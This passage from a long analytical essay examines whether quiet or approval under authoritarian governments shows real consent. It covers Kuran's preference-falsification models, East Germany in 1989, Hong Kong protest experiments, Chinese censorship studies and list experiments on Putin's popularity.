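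In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, Przeworski describes a kind of fear that would be hard to detect with an experiment like Young's. People who live for years under preventive repression learn not to do certain things or voice certain thoughts, and obeying becomes instinctive, so they no longer weigh the risk each time. Fear still causes their behaviour, but they do not experience it as fear, or even as a limit on their freedom.

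Przeworski gives an example of this difficulty from a visit to the University of Havana, where a friend of his asked a dean of economics whether she believed what Marx wrote in *Capital*. She looked at him without comprehension and answered, "It is in the program, so I teach it." Przeworski cannot tell whether she acted out of fear or mere conformity, and she might not have known herself.

If Przeworski is right, people who say that fear has nothing to do with their silence may be sincere and mistaken. But the idea of habitual fear is easy to abuse, because a critic can attribute every report of contentment to it, and no answer could then prove the critic wrong. Przeworski draws on his own life in communist Poland and on Lisa Wedeen's ethnographic work in Syria, which make the mechanism believable but don't show how common it is. A better test is what people do after the threat has gone,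 although the habit may take years to fade.

### When people want the repression

Many people welcome repression when it falls on somebody else, as the popular support for purges under Stalin and Mao shows. Przeworski argues that repressing one group can win over another. Sometimes it caters to prejudice, as with the persecution of Muslims in Myanmar, and sometimes it brings material gains. When Nazi Germany restricted Jews' access to certain professions, many non-Jewish Germans welcomed the resulting opportunities. The purges also protected Stalin and Mao by turning popular anger against "bureaucrats".

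Repression can also change what people think of its targets. In Titova and colleagues' model, the public does not know whether activists would help or harm it, and the ruler has more reason to crack down openly on harmful ones. Citizens who see a crackdown therefore think less of the activists. Katerina Tertytchnaya, a political scientist at University College London, found a similar effect in Russia using protest records and a survey experiment. Protesters had more trouble winning public support when the authorities refused to authorise their protest. Russians who turn against a banned protest may be sincere, but the ban helped form their opinion.

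Titova and colleagues also estimate that repression of activists whom the Russian public sees as beneficial declined between 2020 and 2025, and they take this as a sign that more people regarded the state's coercion as legitimate. The estimate relies on approval ratings for the opposition from a polling organisation with ties to the government. Respondents who fear the police may not tell such a pollster that they sympathise with the opposition, so the decline could reflect deterrence as well as a change in opinion.

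When repression is popular, it weakens any argument that treats the whole population as frightened. Mass arrests do not prove that most people oppose the government, because the arrests may have pleased more people than they scared. Most people may be quiet because they approve of the arrests, even though the targeted minority may be quiet only because they fear punishment for speaking.

Even sincere support of this kind is poor evidence that people will trade their own liberty for prosperity. The Germans who gained materially from the exclusion of Jewish professionals may have supported the government because of that gain. But it came from taking away the liberty of Jews, so the support of these Germans shows little about how much of their own liberty they would have given up.

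## Why opponents of a government stay quiet together

The threat of punishment silences large groups partly because each person decides alone whether to risk protesting. When a million people want their government gone, one extra protester hardly changes the chance that it will fall, yet that protester faces the full punishment. Anyone who stays home benefits just as much if the others succeed.

Opponents of a government can stay quiet together because of the free-rider problem. This is a kind of collective-action problem, in which many people want a change but each has reason not to act for it alone. Suppose that a citizen values a new government a thousand times as much as avoiding a beating, that every marcher is beaten, and that one more marcher raises the chance of a new government by one in a million. The expected benefit of marching is then worth only a thousandth as much as avoiding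 the beating, so the citizen stays home. An observer can infer from this only that the citizen values a new government less than avoiding a million beatings.

The economist Mancur Olson concluded that large groups can act together only if they reward people who take part or punish those who don't. Centola (2013) describes an influential reply by Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver. They argued that early contributions can make later ones more worthwhile, so a movement may grow without these rewards or punishments once enough people have started it.

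Free-riding also doesn't make quiet inevitable. Susanne Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, gives an example with ten people who would all gain equally from a change of regime. The change is worth 1 to each of them and needs at least three participants. Each person knows their own cost of taking part, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and takes part only if the chance of being the decisive third participant is greater than that cost. The example has three equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that nobody can improve on by acting differently alone. Lohmann calculated the highest cost that people will bear in each, and the chances of success follow from those figures:

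| Highest cost people will bear | Chance that a given person takes part | Chance that the revolt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.036 | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.282 | 28.2% | 57% |

All ten people want the change equally in every row. They stay home in the first row because nobody can be the decisive third participant if the other nine do nothing. They revolt more often in the last row because each expects others to take part. Lohmann acknowledges that models like this one have trouble explaining crowds of thousands or millions, where hardly anyone could expect to be decisive.

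### Reputation and integrity

Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, avoids that difficulty by assuming that people do not take sides in order to change the outcome. They have a private preference, which is what they would choose in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which is what they express in front of others. Kuran calls it preference falsification when people express a public preference that differs from their private one because of perceived pressure. On a scale where 0 is the government's programme and 1 is the opposition's, a person with private preference x chooses a public preference y to maximise:

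value of a public stance = R(y) + N(y, given x)

R is the reputational utility of the stance, meaning the rewards and punishments other people attach to it. R grows as more people publicly take the same side. N is the utility of integrity, which falls as a person's public preference moves away from their private one, because people dislike pretending.

Kuran's formula leaves out the value of living under one government rather than another because one person's stance has almost no effect on who rules. Public support therefore cannot measure how much people value the social order. Their private preference affects which side they take publicly only through the discomfort of hiding it, and a large enough punishment outweighs that discomfort.

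Suppose the reputational utility of joining either side equals the share of people who publicly support it, and complete integrity is worth 0.6. Someone who privately agrees with the opposition on everything, but expects nobody else to oppose the government, gets 1 from supporting the government and 0.6 from opposing it. This person supports the government, and so does everyone else with the same views and expectations. Everyone can therefore want the opposition's programme and still publicly support the government, just as sincere loyalists would. Only people who value their integrity at more than 1 would speak out alone.

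With the same figures, complete opponents of the government join the opposition once they expect its share to exceed 20%, and complete supporters join once they expect it to exceed 80%. A victorious revolution may therefore include many people who preferred the old regime. Kuran thinks this helps explain why revolutionary governments often persecute their own followers, since the new rulers cannot tell who sincerely supports them.

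Crowds can thus be as misleading as silence. In *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), Kuran points out that a person who joins a riot against the government shows that they prefer rioting to not rioting, but they may not want a new government. They may have joined because staying out had become dangerous. Protest is much better evidence of opposition when the danger lies in joining than when it lies in staying out.

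The 1989 model allows people only two public positions, although real people can also moderate what they say. In a review of Kuran's later book on preference falsification, Rasmusen (1998) gives the example of someone whose own view is at 30 on a scale but who would be most popular if they declared 70. This person will probably declare something in between.

### How one person's threshold can matter

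Kuran published a simpler version of the model in 1991, and the University of Rochester's *COU 4*, a set of course exercises, explains its logic. Each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must be in opposition before that person will join. The threshold combines everything that affects the decision, including private preference, fear and how much the person values integrity.

In Kuran's example, ten people have the thresholds in the first row of this table. The other two rows change one or two of them:

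| Thresholds (% of the group already in opposition) | Average | People who end up in opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 2 |

In the first row, the person with a threshold of 0 opposes the government alone. They make up 10% of the group, and nobody else will join until 20% have. In the second row, one person's threshold has fallen from 20 to 10, perhaps because an official insulted them. They join, bringing the opposition to 20%. That is enough for the next person to join, and so on until nine people are in opposition. The last person never joins, because they would do so only if the whole group, including themselves, already had. In the third row, the thresholds jump from 10 to 30, so the process stops after two people.

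Eight people switch sides between the first row and the second, although only one of them has changed in any way. An observer who inferred preferences from behavior would count the other seven as supporters of the government one day and opponents the next.

Larger groups can be just as sensitive. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) discusses a group of 100 people whose thresholds average 25 participants. A single instigator can set off everyone else only if the thresholds are spread out enough, with a standard deviation of about 12.2. An outsider can't predict whether such a group will stay quiet without knowing how its members' thresholds vary, which the members themselves seldom know.

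In the 1989 paper, Kuran proposed a measure of hidden instability in a quiet country. This "revolutionary potential" is the shift in public opposition that a revolution would bring, minus the jump in expected opposition needed to start one, with both expressed as shares of the largest possible shift. In two of Kuran's examples, the government has 100% public support. In the first, everybody would publicly oppose the government if people came to expect more than 20% opposition, so the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In the second, no change in expectations could start a revolution, so the potential is 0.

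Growing discontent does not necessarily end the quiet. In another of Kuran's examples, 20% of people completely agree with the opposition in private, yet nobody will be the first to admit it. A government can also provoke protest by becoming milder, since criticizing it is then less risky. Kuran argues that the Shah of Iran helped the opposition grow when he gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians before military tribunals. Protest may therefore increase because people are less afraid, even if they are no more discontented.

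### East Germany in 1989

East Germany was quiet for a long time before its government fell. According to Lohmann, the authorities violently suppressed a revolt of 500,000 people in June 1953, and mass demonstrations were then unheard of until 1989. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* recounts that about 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig on 4 September that year, with banners calling for an open country. People demonstrated in the city on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September, and more than 300,000 took part on 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

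Few East Germans had expected the revolution of 1989. Four months after the Wall fell, the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked them whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said they had, another 18% had expected one but not so fast, and 76% were completely surprised. People tend to exaggerate what they foresaw once they know the outcome, so the true share who expected a revolution was probably even smaller. On the related question of reunification, only 23% of West Germans in 1989 thought that the two states would definitely or probably unite in the foreseeable future, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*.

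The speed of East Germany's collapse is hard to reconcile with the view that 36 years of quiet reflected a settled preference for the regime. Hundreds of thousands of people would have had to change their minds within about nine weeks. In Kuran's explanation, many already opposed the government and found out in autumn 1989 how many others did. The demonstrations alone do not show how many people had already been opposed, because some marchers may have joined only once the opposition looked likely to win. The free election of March 1990 is better evidence of what East Germans wanted.

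*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) offers a somewhat different explanation, in which people also learned about the government itself. It studies 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 and treats them as an informational cascade, in which people learn from what others do and then act on it. Each East German knew about their own bad experiences but not how badly the regime treated everyone else. A large turnout showed that such experiences were common. Moderates' participation was the most informative, since committed dissidents would have marched anyway. If Lohmann is right, some East Germans had accepted the government without knowing what it was like, and changed their private preferences in 1989 because they learned facts that other people's silence had hidden.

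Researchers cannot easily establish afterwards what the protesters believed. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues had 1,300 Leipzig residents surveyed in November and December 1990, and a large share said they believed their own actions were politically influential. Opp's team concluded that people overcame the free-rider problem because they overestimated their own influence. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded and might have answered differently if the protests had failed. Opp replied in print that survey answers are better evidence of the protesters' attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions. That is a fair criticism of the model, but it doesn't remove the problem of hindsight.

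Opponents may stay quiet even when they know how numerous they are. For example, Przeworski describes Poles who expected the Soviet Army to keep the regime in power. In terms of Kuran's model, opposing the government remained unrewarding even if nearly everyone privately agreed with the opposition, so learning about one another's views would have changed little. Their outward support for the regime depended on what they expected Moscow to do.

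### Two experiments in Hong Kong

Most research on protest movements starts after they have become large, which excludes the movements that failed to grow. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) could measure people's expectations in advance because Hong Kong's democrats marched every year on 1 July. A week before a march, they asked more than 1,200 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go and how many of their classmates they thought would go, and paid them for accurate guesses about their classmates. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many classmates actually planned to attend.

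Kuran's model implies that people should be more willing to join when they expect a larger opposition, but the students did the opposite:

| What the student had believed | Effect on expected turnout | Effect on the student's own attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Too few classmates planned to go | Rose | Fell |
| Too many classmates planned to go | Fell | Rose |

All four effects were statistically significant. The students reported their own attendance, and fear may have kept some from admitting that they went. Cantoni and colleagues tested for this with list experiments, which ask people how many items on a list they agree with but not which ones. The students seemed willing to report sensitive political attitudes truthfully. It is also unlikely that they were trying to please the researchers or had learned that the movement was more worthwhile than they had thought, because in either case news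 of a high turnout would have increased attendance.

Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result, though the evidence for each is tentative. Students may have been free-riding on a march that seemed likely to be large enough without them. They also thought a larger protest was more likely both to succeed and to provoke a crackdown. Some may have wanted to show their commitment, which is easier in a small crowd.

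Fear of a crackdown weakens Kuran and Lohmann's shared assumption that protesters are safer in larger numbers. Tom Slee (2012) had already questioned this assumption in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, pointing out that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. A government can ignore a small protest but may feel compelled to crush a large one. If so, opponents might stay at home because they expect a large turnout.

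The experiment does not refute Kuran's model for all governments. Cantoni and colleagues attribute their result to two conditions: the march belonged to a long-running movement, and the Hong Kong government of the time protected basic rights of association and expression. They think people may be more inclined to follow one another in a single confrontation that will end with the fall of a dictator or the defeat of the movement. But the experiment does show another way that turnout can differ from preference. The researchers changed whether students marched by telling them what their classmates planned to do, so a student's absence was not a reliable sign that the student opposed the march's aims.

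A second experiment makes this separation clearer. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) offered randomly chosen students at the same university HK$350 to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 2017 march. The task took about five minutes but required them to be at the march. The researchers made some of the other students a similar offer to measure crowding at metro stations, to check whether the money itself affected later behaviour. The study followed 849 students with complete data.

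The offer raised attendance at the 2017 march by about 10 percentage points. A year later, with no new payment for marching, attendance was still about 5 points higher among students who had received the offer. The offer hardly changed their political beliefs and preferences in the short run and had no statistically significant effect on them after a year. The lasting increase in attendance was concentrated among students in groups where at least half of the members had received the offer. These students also reported more new friendships with politically active people.

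Friends therefore seem to draw people into protests even if a large turnout among strangers keeps them away. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that marching with friends may be more enjoyable or easier to organise, and that people may want to live up to a political identity they share with their friends. Attendance in 2018 was probably higher because these students' social lives had changed, but an observer who saw only the attendance might have concluded that their support for democracy had grown. A government that breaks up student groups or keeps dissidents apart could also reduce protest without changing anyone's opinion.

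Both studies involved students at one university who could march legally, and the 2017 and 2018 marches were peaceful, so the studies do not show how people behave when protesters go to prison. A statistically insignificant effect on beliefs also doesn't prove that beliefs stayed exactly the same. But the experiments show that political behavior can change substantially without a corresponding change in political preferences, even where people have much less to fear.

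### Explaining revolutions only afterwards

Slee objects that we can diagnose preference falsification only after an uprising. Before one, a nation of people hiding their opposition looks the same as a nation of contented people. A believer in Kuran's theory can therefore claim that people are pretending whether the government falls or survives. Slee also notes that Kuran says nothing about why no internal uprising succeeded in Nazi Germany or Fascist Italy, where the public may have been falsifying its preferences or may have sincerely supported the regime.

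This is a serious objection to using the theory to claim that a particular quiet country is full of secret opponents. But it does not support inferring consent from quiet, which also requires a visible difference between the two nations. Slee also overstates the similarity between them, because people who hide their opposition in public may reveal it in private. Kuran reports that some senior Iranian bureaucrats criticised the Shah's lavish celebrations of the Persian monarchy, but only among family and close friends.

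A more radical objection is that the distinction between private support and obedience has no political meaning. Slee quotes Hannah Arendt's remark that "in politics obedience and support are the same", and an essay by Xavier Marquez, who doubts that it makes sense to ask how much "genuine" support the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi had, apart from the threats and rewards that made people obey. Ignoring the distinction may be reasonable when explaining how a ruler stays in power, since soldiers who obey reluctantly still obey. But anyone who cites quiet as evidence of what people value needs the distinction, because threats can make people with completely different values obey.

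Kuran presented his theory in March 1988, when most observers still expected the communist governments of Eastern Europe to last. It explained how a seemingly secure government could collapse within weeks and surprise even its opponents, as several of them did in 1989. This counts in the theory's favour, although Kuran did not predict which governments would fall or when. He chose his main historical cases, the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions, because they were surprising, so a fair test would also include the many governments that faced little open opposition and did not fall.

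Later models often have the weakness that Slee describes. *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025) simulates uprisings in which one person's rebellion can set off a mass revolt. Opposition grows suddenly if rebels form lasting new connections, and gradually if the network stays fixed. The study places Tunisia's uprising in the sudden category because trade unions, parties and social movements took it up and built new connections. That reading is plausible, but because the model can produce either pattern, it is little help in predicting an uprising unless someone can measure how those connections will develop.

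Kuran hoped that pollsters would eventually track private preferences and so measure a country's revolutionary potential. But he saw a limit to such forecasts, because announcing a high potential might show opponents how numerous they were and lead them to start the revolution, or it might lead the government to act in time to prevent it.

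## Censorship and support that rests on controlled information

People can also support a government sincerely because they don't know things that would change their minds. A secret ballot would record the same support, but that support may depend on what the government lets people learn about its record, the alternatives and one another. When someone chooses between two options after hearing misleading descriptions of both, the choice does not show which they would prefer if they knew what each was like.

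Censorship can produce sincere approval. Suppose that a competent government has a scandal in 20% of months and an incompetent one in 60%, and that a citizen thinks the two equally likely. With a free press, a month without news of a scandal should raise the citizen's estimate that the government is competent from 50% to 67%. If censors suppress nine scandals in ten, the same month should raise it only to 51%, because such a month is then almost as likely under an incompetent government (94%) as under a competent one (98%). A citizen who forgets about the censors will still arrive at 67%. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, Przeworski suggests that real people make this mistake, and that censorship works because they do not think about information they do not see.

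### From open violence to managed information

Dictators such as Stalin and Mao killed or imprisoned huge numbers of people, and many rulers of that era publicised their brutality to frighten everyone else. Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue in *Informational Autocrats* that a newer kind of ruler survives mainly by convincing the public that the government is competent and public-spirited. These rulers hold elections and talk about economic performance much as democratic politicians do, and they avoid mass violence because it would damage that image. Examples include Vladimir Putin in Russia, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Viktor Orbán in Hungary. Lee Kuan Yew was a pioneer of this approach in Singapore.

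Guriev and Treisman collected data up to 2015 on leaders who took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years in a non-democracy. They grouped the leaders by the decade in which they took office:

| Record of the leader | Earlier group | Took office in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the peak year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
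| Accused of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

Guriev and Treisman think killings may have fallen even more than the records show, because human rights groups now report abuses more thoroughly. But they also argue that newer autocrats hide their violence, which would make the recorded decline larger than the real one. Some rulers have switched to punishments that attract less attention. Fidel Castro jailed some Cuban dissidents for more than ten years, while his brother Raúl held them for a few days at a time. A fall in killings therefore does not mean that people can safely object.

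The theory predicts that people who know more about the government will think less of it. Guriev and Treisman tested this with the Gallup World Poll, an international survey. Highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of their government in democracies, but they tend to be more critical of it in authoritarian states, where they are also more aware of media censorship. This fits the theory, but education changes people's values and interests as well as their knowledge, so the comparison can't show that information explains the difference.

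### What Chinese censors delete

Chinese websites employ people to read users' posts and delete those the authorities would object to. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 sites in the first half of 2011 before the censors reached them, then checked which had disappeared. The censors had removed about 13%.

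King and colleagues identified 87 surges in discussion and compared the share of posts deleted during each surge with the share deleted at other times. When a surge concerned a protest or another event that might lead people to act together, the deletion rate rose by 27 percentage points on average. The rate fell slightly when the surge concerned government policy or other news. In the three collective-action events the researchers examined most closely, censors deleted about 80% of posts, whether the posts criticised the state or supported it. In three policy and news topics, including the one-child policy and corruption, they deleted about 10% of both kinds.

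For example, the censors left up a post that called a city government in Shaanxi "shameless with greed", and another that accused the Communist Party of breaking its promise of democracy. But they deleted a post that praised the government's housing policy, because it discussed a bombing in Fuzhou. They also deleted a false rumour that the iodine in salt protects against radiation, which had set off a rush to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, which they deleted at high rates throughout.

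The study could not detect posts that software blocked before publication, or anything people were too frightened to write. To address the first problem, King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, wrote their own posts and randomly assigned them to accounts. They submitted 1,200 posts from 200 accounts on 100 sites, according to PDEL's summary of the project, *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*. Two-thirds of the sites held some posts for review, but the experiment found the same pattern as the earlier study, and even criticism of top leaders got through.

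*Dilemma of Criticism*, however, cites a study which concluded that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Both findings could be right if censors are stricter with news organisations than with individuals. The 2011 data predate Xi Jinping's leadership, so they may not describe censorship in China today.

If King and colleagues are right, Chinese internet users in 2011 could easily learn that others were angry, but not that others were ready to act. In Lohmann's account of East Germany, the size of the crowds in Leipzig showed people how widespread discontent was. Chinese censors deleted news of similar crowds. The absence of protest is also a poor measure of contentment, since an observer who counted only protests would have missed thousands of scathing posts that censors left up.

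### Beijing students with an uncensored internet

China also blocks many foreign news sites, and people can get round the block with cheap software. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied what happens when they do by running an experiment with students at two universities in Beijing. They recruited 1,807 students in November 2015 and set aside 331 who already used such software. They randomly gave two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to a premium service. They also randomly chose two-thirds to receive four months of encouragement to read foreign news. In all, 1,372 students completed the final survey in April 2017.

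Free access alone had almost no effect on what students read. Only 55% activated the uncensored service, while 86% of students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video site activated theirs. Fewer than 5% of the service's active users who received no encouragement regularly visited foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang first encouraged students with two months of newsletters about blocked news sites, but these newsletters made little difference to students' reading. For the next two months, they offered $2.50 for a correct answer in each of four quizzes, and students could find the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of The New York Times. Students who had activated the service then spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on that site. They kept reading it after the payments stopped, and they read more when it covered events that the Chinese media had ignored. At the end, 23%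 of the students who had received both access and encouragement paid to renew the service.

These students' opinions also changed. Compared with students who had not been reading foreign news, they:

- rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10
- rated the government's economic performance about 1.3 points lower on the same scale
- predicted economic growth 0.9 percentage points lower
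- were 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, compared with 21.1% of the others.

Students given both access to the sites and encouragement to visit them were no more likely to report joining protests. Another group received the encouragement without access, and their opinions hardly differed from those of other students without access. The change in opinions therefore probably came from what students read rather than from a wish to please the researchers. Fear also does not seem to have distorted the answers much. When asked directly at the start of the study, 68.9% of students declined to say that they completely trusted the central government. A list experiment, which hides individual answers, gave an estimate of 69.7%.

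Some of the students' earlier approval therefore depended on censorship, but much of it survived. Chen and Yang report that trust fell by 21.3%, which implies that the average went from about 7.4 to about 5.8, still above the middle of the scale. The students' new beliefs were not always more accurate. Their forecast for the Shanghai stock market was slightly too pessimistic, and their forecast for American growth moved further from the truth.

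### What low demand for foreign news means

Most students ignored uncensored news when it was free and took less than a minute to set up. They did not want it at that moment, which counts against the idea of a population desperate for forbidden news. But a few small payments were enough to create a lasting habit of reading it, so the students' first choice was a poor guide to what they would want once they had tried it.

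Chen and Yang think that students underestimated how much they would learn. More than 99% knew that China censors the internet, yet many doubted that foreign newspapers would add much to the domestic ones. Those who read The New York Times came to value foreign news more. Chen and Yang do not rule out other explanations, such as habit or the effort of getting used to a new source.

They consider fear an unlikely explanation, because payments of $2.50 would hardly persuade a frightened student to read banned news. They also note that most participants used the service to visit pornographic sites, although they knew it logged their activity. This is weaker evidence, since people may risk embarrassment but not trouble with the police. The students most afraid of political trouble may also have declined to join the study.

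The renewals overstate the demand for news. Nearly as many of the students who received access without encouragement, about 21%, intended to keep the service, though they had read almost no foreign news. They presumably wanted Google, social media and entertainment. The participants were mostly students at an elite university, so some effects could be larger or smaller among other Chinese citizens.

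Low demand for uncensored news makes censorship effective even when people can get round it. Students told their friends little about what they learned. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. A government can therefore leave a gap in its censorship that most people don't use, and this does not show that they have knowingly accepted censorship in exchange for prosperity.

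### Approval that depends on other people's approval

People also form opinions of a ruler from what they think everyone else believes. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Popularity*, tested this with four surveys in Russia between November 2020 and September 2021. About two-thirds of Russians then approved of Putin, which was high by most standards but below the more than 80% who approved in the years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. So the researchers could truthfully tell some respondents that a strong and stable majority approved of him, and others that his approval was lower than in recent years. They told a control group nothing about his approval.

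| Survey | Support for Putin in the control group | Effect of the "high" message | Effect of the "low" message |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 63% | −2 points | −8 points |
| June 2021 | 52% | +1 point | −6 points |
| August 2021, direct question | 56% | 0 points | −11 points |
| August 2021, list experiment | 56% | −5 points | −12 points |
| September 2021 | 67% | −2 points | −7 points |

The "high" message had no statistically significant effect. The "low" message reduced support every time, although the June result was significant only at the 10% level. Support fell by about the same amount in the direct question and the list experiment, so some people seem to have sincerely changed their minds. If the message had only made critics feel safer about admitting their views, support should have fallen in the direct question but not in the list experiment.

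Buckley and colleagues suggest that the "high" message had no effect because it told people what they already believed, or because people pay more attention to bad news. They cannot say why the "low" message reduced approval. Respondents may have wanted to agree with the majority, or reasoned that a president who is losing support must be doing something wrong. In either case, their approval fell although they had learned nothing new about Putin's policies. But most of Putin's support survived the "low" message, so these experiments don't show that it was an illusion.

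A different kind of good news, high election turnout, did raise trust in a later experiment. In the FREE Network policy brief *Do Election Results Shape Legitimacy Perceptions in Autocracy?*, Arbuzova (2026) asked 1,603 Russian voters to judge a hypothetical government after an upcoming election. Compared with people who read nothing about the result, those who read that turnout would be 38% trusted the government 0.77 points less on a ten-point scale, and those who read that it would be 66% trusted it 0.68 points more. Adding that the leading party would win 72% of the vote made no significant difference.

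Surprise may explain why good news mattered here but not in Buckley and colleagues' surveys. Trust rose when the stated turnout was higher than the respondent remembered from past elections, and fell when it was lower. The 72% vote share was close to the 65% that the average respondent remembered, so it was not very surprising.

Only supporters of the ruling party, United Russia, responded to the turnout figures. Opposition supporters and people who thought that officials often miscounted votes did not. In *Electoral Manipulation and Regime Support*, Reuter and Szakonyi (2021) found that when Russians learned that ruling-party candidates had committed fraud, strong supporters of the regime withdrew much more support than weak ones did. Strong supporters were also more likely to have believed that elections were fair. Their sincere support therefore rests partly on a belief about elections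 that the government has good reason to protect.

The government may act on this. In a longer paper, *Fraud and Legitimacy*, Arbuzova (2025) estimated that electoral fraud increased more at the 2021 legislative election in places that had larger protests against the 2018 pension reform. Impressive results may have been most useful where protests had damaged the government's image. But Arbuzova's survey experiment concerned an imaginary government and measured trust only moments after people read the figures, so it can't show how long a real election result would affect opinion.

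Beliefs about other people can also change whether citizens speak up. In September 2023, the Chinese government invited comments on a draft law against "harming national sentiments". Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, showed more than 2,000 people either one-minute videos about the law or no video, then offered to submit their comments anonymously to the government. In the control group, 11.4% submitted criticism. Videos attacking the law raised that share by 6.6 percentage points, and nationalist videos supporting it lowered it by 4.8 points.

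Participants thought other people were less tolerant of the law's critics than they themselves were. In the first experiment, an emotional nationalist video discouraged criticism more than a calm one. This difference disappeared in a second experiment with about 500 people, in which Fisman and colleagues showed the videos and then revealed what earlier participants really thought of critics. Fisman and colleagues infer that the videos had worked largely by changing what people thought others believed. The evidence is indirect, because the second experiment compared only two versions of the nationalist message. Six months later, the researchers could no longer detect the videos' effects, but few of the original participants replied, and real users may see such videos every day.

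### Przeworski's two objections

Przeworski doubts that anyone can show how much approval is due to censorship and propaganda. Doing so would require knowing what people would think if they had heard a range of views, and he says that such counterfactuals are "unverifiable by construction".

This is right about a whole country, because nobody can rerun the past 40 years of Chinese history with a free press. But an experiment can estimate a smaller counterfactual by comparing similar groups, and Przeworski cites Chen and Yang's study as an attempt to do so. The study shows roughly what certain students would have thought in 2017 if they had been reading The New York Times, but not what they would have thought if everyone around them could read it too, or if they had grown up with competing parties and newspapers.

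Free information also may not always make people more critical. Chen and Yang cite Kern and Hainmueller (2009), who found that East Germans who watched West German television became more supportive of the East German regime. Chen and Yang also cite a study in which selected foreign news articles about other countries made Chinese readers more favourable to China, at least in the short run.

This uncertainty is just as much a problem for those who cite approval as evidence of a free trade. They need to know that people would still accept the arrangement if they could learn what it involved, and they cannot know this if nobody can verify what people would think with free information.

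Przeworski also objects that he knows of no evidence that manipulating information has saved an autocrat who would otherwise have fallen, and none of these experiments provides any. The closest thing to a test with real votes found a modest effect. In *Going Negative in Autocracy*, researchers handed out about 130,000 copies of a newspaper critical of the incumbent before a mayoral election in Moscow, and the incumbent's vote share was 1.7 percentage points lower at the affected polling stations. One newspaper is little exposure compared with years of state television, but the result gives no reason to think that free information would quickly bring down a popular ruler.

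One of these two objections weakens the other, though. To show that manipulation saved an autocrat, a researcher would have to know that the autocrat would have fallen without it, and Przeworski calls that kind of counterfactual unverifiable. We would therefore expect a lack of proven cases whether or not manipulation has ever saved an autocrat. Manipulation can also change what we can infer about people's values from approval, even if it doesn't decide whether a government survives. A ruler whose approval would fall from 67% to 60% without manipulation might still be secure, but some of that approval would depend on what people had been told.

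Przeworski's former peasants in Chongqing can see that their own lives have improved, but they need outside information to judge how fast the national economy is growing, how much money officials have stolen or whether another government would have done better. Chen and Yang's students changed their assessment of the economy when they got such information.

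## How surveys try to separate support from fear

Opinion polls in authoritarian countries often find that large majorities approve of the government, but frightened people may say they approve even if they don't. The list experiment is the most common way to get around this problem.

### How a list experiment works

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, describe one that they ran in Russia in January 2015 with about 1,600 people:

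1. They randomly divided the respondents into two groups.
2. They showed one group the names of three politicians: Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov. They showed the other group the same names plus Vladimir Putin.
3. They asked everyone how many of the politicians on the list they supported, but not which ones.
4. They compared the two groups' average answers.

Respondents supported an average of 1.11 politicians when the list left out Putin and 1.92 when it included him. Chance decided who saw which list, so both groups should have supported about the same number of the other three politicians. The extra 0.81 therefore comes from Putin, so about 81% of respondents supported him. When the interviewers asked directly, 86% said they did.

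A respondent who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether they support Putin, because the two might not include him. But an answer of "four" shows that they do, and "none" that they don't. Researchers therefore try to choose lists that few people would accept or reject completely. This was difficult in Russia, where most politicians are unpopular, but Frye and colleagues found little evidence that it distorted their results much.

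The method relies on two assumptions. People must count the sensitive item honestly, and adding it must not change how they count the others.

Even if both assumptions hold, the estimates are imprecise. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) calculated that in a typical survey of 2,000 people, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points for a direct question and 4.1 for a list experiment. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision. In the Russian example, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two methods runs from 16 points of exaggerated support to 5 points of understated support, so the result is compatible with both complete honesty and a good deal of lying.

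Frye and colleagues repeated the experiment in March, and in both months they also used a list of past leaders (Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin). All four estimates fell between 79% and 81%. In their original article, *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), they concluded that most of the support was genuine.

### Larger gaps in China

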